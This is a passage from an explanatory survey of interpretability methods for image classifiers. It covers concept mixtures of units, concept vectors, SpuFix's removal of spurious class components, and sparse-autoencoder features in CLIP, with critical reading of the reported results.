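Mixtures did worse mainly on rare concepts and very small objects. Of the 133 concepts they detected less accurately in conv5, 103 had at most 20 training images, which is very few for learning 256 weights.

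A single unit can also help represent several concepts. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable there, because 682 concepts are matched to only 64 units. A clearer example is a conv5 unit that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Deleting it would probably make all three harder to recognise.

Dissection labels are still a reasonable first guess at which units help represent a concept. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the mixture.

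The results also cast doubt on the 2017 finding that networks trained without human labels detect few objects. In such networks, mixtures scored 5 to 6 times as high as single units, compared with 2 to 4 times in networks trained with labels. Some of the concepts that seemed to be missing were probably spread over several units.

Net2Vec shows that a mixture of units contains information about a concept, but Fong and Vedaldi didn't remove any mixtures to see whether the classifier relies on them. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu did remove groups of units. They linked units in successive layers when the units' labels had related meanings, and found a group of 27 units in an AlexNet that matched six clothing concepts.

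Top-5 accuracy is the share of images with the correct class among the network's five best guesses. Removing the group lowered it by 8 points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms. Removing only the units labelled "jersey" lowered it by 5 points for clothing stores and gift shops, and by 2 points for castles. This fits the idea that several units contribute to recognising clothes. However, the group is also larger than the "jersey" set, which could also explain the difference. A comparison with 27 random units would be needed to separate the two explanations.

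### Splitting one unit's images into groups

Net2Vec needs labelled images of every concept. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a polysemantic unit and look for its separate concepts without labels. They used a late layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network with 2,048 units in that layer:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the unit most.
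2. Record the average activation of every unit in the layer for each image, and group images whose lists of activations are close together. A distance limit determines the number of groups.
3. Assign the images to that number of groups with a second clustering method, and discard outliers and groups of fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations within each group and rescale the result to length 1. This is the concept vector.

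Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method gave it one vector for each. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes. With a strict distance limit, the method separated scuba divers from coral and similar scenes, but with a looser one it combined them. The number of concepts in a unit therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher wants to divide them.

Eight people, three of them experts, looked at images that matched the vectors from the first eight units. They always spotted the one image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. Spotting the odd image was fairly easy, since it could come from the other concept in the same unit, as with the unit that responds to both apples and sports.

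O'Mahony and colleagues didn't edit the classifier. Their method averages activations without first subtracting what all images have in common, so the apple vector and the sports vector, for example, probably share a large component. Removing either one could therefore affect many unrelated images.

### Removing components from a class score

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoid this problem by subtracting the average first. They also restrict each edit to one class. If φ(x) contains the activations of the last hidden layer and w_k the weights leading to class k, they compute

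ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x),

where ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own weight. The entries of ψ_k(x) add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the training images of the class vary most,

v₁ = argmax over ‖v‖ = 1 of Σ_s ⟨v, ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k⟩²,

where ψ̄_k is the class average. Each further component v_l maximises the same sum while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Its contribution to the class score is

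α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ · ⟨v_l, ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k⟩,

where ⟨1, v_l⟩ is the sum of the entries of v_l.

Looking for variation is a sensible way to find misleading cues that appear in only some of a class's images. For example, about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show a bird feeder, and the second of the five hummingbird components shown in the paper responds to feeders.

A person still has to recognise the cue. The researchers used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because changing a grey image to increase a component in such a network produces a recognisable picture. For each class, a labeller looked at ten of these pictures, along with the training images that best matched each component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 misleading components in 233 classes remained.

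The repair, SpuFix, removes only their positive contributions:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max{α_l(x), 0},

where the sum covers the misleading components of class k. If the feeder component adds 3 to a hummingbird score of 10, the score drops to 7. If the component subtracts 1, the score stays at 10. The scores of all other classes remain the same, whereas deleting a unit affects every class that uses it.

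SpuFix also works on other networks without retraining. For each misleading component, it finds the direction in the new network that follows α_l most closely over the training images of the class:

b = argmax over ‖b‖ = 1 of Σ_s ⟨b, ψ̃_k(x_s) − mean of ψ̃_k⟩ · α_l(x_s),

where ψ̃_k is the new network's version of ψ_k.

To test the repair, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, such as feeders without hummingbirds. For hummingbirds, the cue score is the probability that a network gives a photograph of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than it gives a feeder photograph. The table shows the average score over the 100 classes. A network that doesn't rely on the cues should score close to 1.

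| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Cue score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| BEiT-L/16, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 88.6% → 88.6% | 0.921 → 0.927 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP, first trained on images with text | 88.2% → 88.2% | 0.912 → 0.914 |

The large gain on the ResNet-50 is partly an artefact of the test, because the researchers chose the photographs from those with the highest α_l in that network, and SpuFix removes α_l. The results for the other networks are better evidence, and their gains are much smaller. These gains come with almost no loss of accuracy, though, so the repair is worth using if someone has already done the 13 hours of labelling.

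Neuhaus and colleagues also compared components with single units for finding cues. An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, inspected the five most important units for each class in another adversarially trained ResNet-50. For hummingbirds, all five units highlighted similar images and none revealed the feeder, while the top five components of the same network did. Salient ImageNet reported more misleading features overall (630, compared with 322 for Neuhaus and colleagues), but it used looser criteria and a different network.

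### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components have to be at right angles, so a layer can't have more of them than it has units. A sparse autoencoder allows many more. It turns a layer's activations x into feature activations z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimise

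L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature activations, so it favours explaining an image with few features. Another common version, Top-K, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee that the features match what is in the picture. In the example with snow, dogs and trees, a dog in the snow and three trees both give the activations (3, 3). If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the penalty term is 4.47 for "snow and dog" and 4.24 for "three trees", so training would favour "three trees" even when the picture shows a dog in the snow.

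Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three failures observed in practice. Concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature, and one concept can split into several features. A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that more specialised features cover, so a "bird" feature might not activate for owls.

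Despite these problems, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy for polysemantic units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the activations of image patches in a vision transformer, and argues that researchers should use controlled experiments to test what features mean.

### Switching off features in CLIP

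In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing features reduces reliance on a misleading cue. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and picks the class whose name best fits the image. Their autoencoders turned the 768 values that describe each image patch into 49,152 features.

The researchers divided the training images into a set D_A with the cue and a set D_Ā without it. In each layer, they selected the features

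F = { j : E_{D_A}[f_j(x)] > E_{D_Ā}[f_j(x)] + τ },

where f_j(x) is the activation of feature j and E is the average over a set. A feature qualifies if it is on average more active with the cue than without it, by more than τ. The researchers then set the selected features to zero in one layer at a time.

They tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 and chose one using validation images. In the strict version, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they prioritised the worst group and accepted a drop of up to 4% in the others. The method therefore needs labels for the cue and the groups, as do many repairs for convolutional networks.

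The two tasks were recognising waterbirds despite the background and recognising gender in CelebA despite hair colour, which is the reverse of the usual CelebA task. The researchers applied the same selection rule to CLIP's original units and also removed random features. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy in its best layer, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
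| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Units, strict | 78.89% (layer 0) | 22.43% |
| Features, strict | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.61% (layer 2) |
| Units, relaxed | 80.56% (layer 1) | 22.43% |
| Features, relaxed | 86.67% (layer 9) | 36.60% (layer 5) |
| Random features, relaxed | 78.89% (layers 6 and 9) | 22.59% (layer 11) |

Removing features worked better than removing units in both tasks, and the random control shows that the choice of features mattered. But the strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages differ by multiples of 1/180, so the worst group apparently contains 180 photographs. The strict gain of 3.3 points is then six more photographs classified correctly, and the relaxed gain is 16.

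The other groups also seem to have lost little accuracy. In the best relaxed CelebA result, overall accuracy rose from 92.78% to 94.72%. That is 14 more correct answers if the test set has 720 photographs, a size inferred from the percentages. The worst group gained 16, so the others lost about two. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy rose from 68.81% to 70.07%. If the researchers used the standard test set of 5,794 images, with 642 in the worst group, that group gained about 91 correct answers and the others lost about 18. These losses are net, so one of the other groups could have lost more while another gained.

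The paper's summary table makes the trade-off on Waterbirds look better than it was. For layer 2, it lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% and a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but these figures come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the one with 24.61% worst-group accuracy hardly changed overall accuracy.

Even the best Waterbirds result is poor in absolute terms, because guessing between two classes would give 50%. The repaired convolutional networks reached 80% to 93% on the worst group, but they were trained on Waterbirds and CLIP was not.

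Joseph and colleagues also used features to counter misleading text, the problem that Hernandez and colleagues tackled by deleting text units. They switched off 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total. Accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, a method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input, scored 73%, 66% and 83%. Switching off features alone did better only on the second set, but combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third to 88%. Joseph and colleagues don't report deleting single units for this task.

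### Was it a fair comparison with single units?

The features had more chances to do well than the units did. The table shows results for the best layer, chosen after testing, and for features also the best of several autoencoder types (five for CelebA and three for Waterbirds). A fairer comparison uses only the basic type and averages over all 12 layers. Under the relaxed rule, this gives a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.7% for features and 78.7% for units, and on Waterbirds of 26.9% for features and 22.4% for units. The features still lead, but their average gains over the unedited model are only about 4 points.

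The units were also a weak baseline. Joseph and colleagues seem to have edited the 768 values that CLIP passes from layer to layer. In a convolutional network, each unit replaces negative sums with zero, which favours lining concepts up with single units. CLIP applies no such step to the values it passes on, so there is less reason to expect one of them to represent "blond". On Waterbirds, removing units left worst-group accuracy at 22.43% in every layer, which suggests that the validation step found no useful set of units to delete. The comparison could turn out differently in a scene-trained VGG-16 with units labelled by dissection.

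The features have an advantage partly because there are more of them. Joseph and colleagues raised features and units in the last layer to high values and counted how many of 5,000 words they could make CLIP strongly favour. They could do this for about 550 words with a quarter of the features (about 12,000) and for about 50 words with a quarter of the units (192), which is more words per unit than per feature. A similar share of features and units, 10% to 15% in the deeper layers, had a strong, focused effect.

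### Do the features match concepts?

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how well vision autoencoders isolate concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a score from research on language models. A language model reads captions of image patches and describes what activates a feature. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

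Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with common measures such as sparsity, reconstruction error and how similar the features' directions are, using three datasets and three kinds of vision transformer. The common measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another, so an autoencoder that does well on one of them may not have understandable features. Half of the new score's test images are among those that activate the feature most, so, like many scores for unit labels, it may not reflect the feature's weaker responses.

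Klotz and colleagues compared features directly with concepts people marked in images. They also built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If a set of features represents stripes, at least one should switch on when the stripes appear.

They first checked whether each measure could distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights. Of those they evaluated, only their own did so reliably. Larger autoencoders matched the marked concepts better, partly because they have more features to choose from, just as wider layers have more units in network dissection. But they often responded less reliably when a single attribute changed. The researchers recommend a moderate number of features.

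They also found that small groups of features consistently matched concepts better than single features did. For example, one feature may respond to stripes and another to the belly, so only the two together identify a striped belly. Switching off just the best-matching feature may therefore leave part of the concept in place, as deleting a single unit can.
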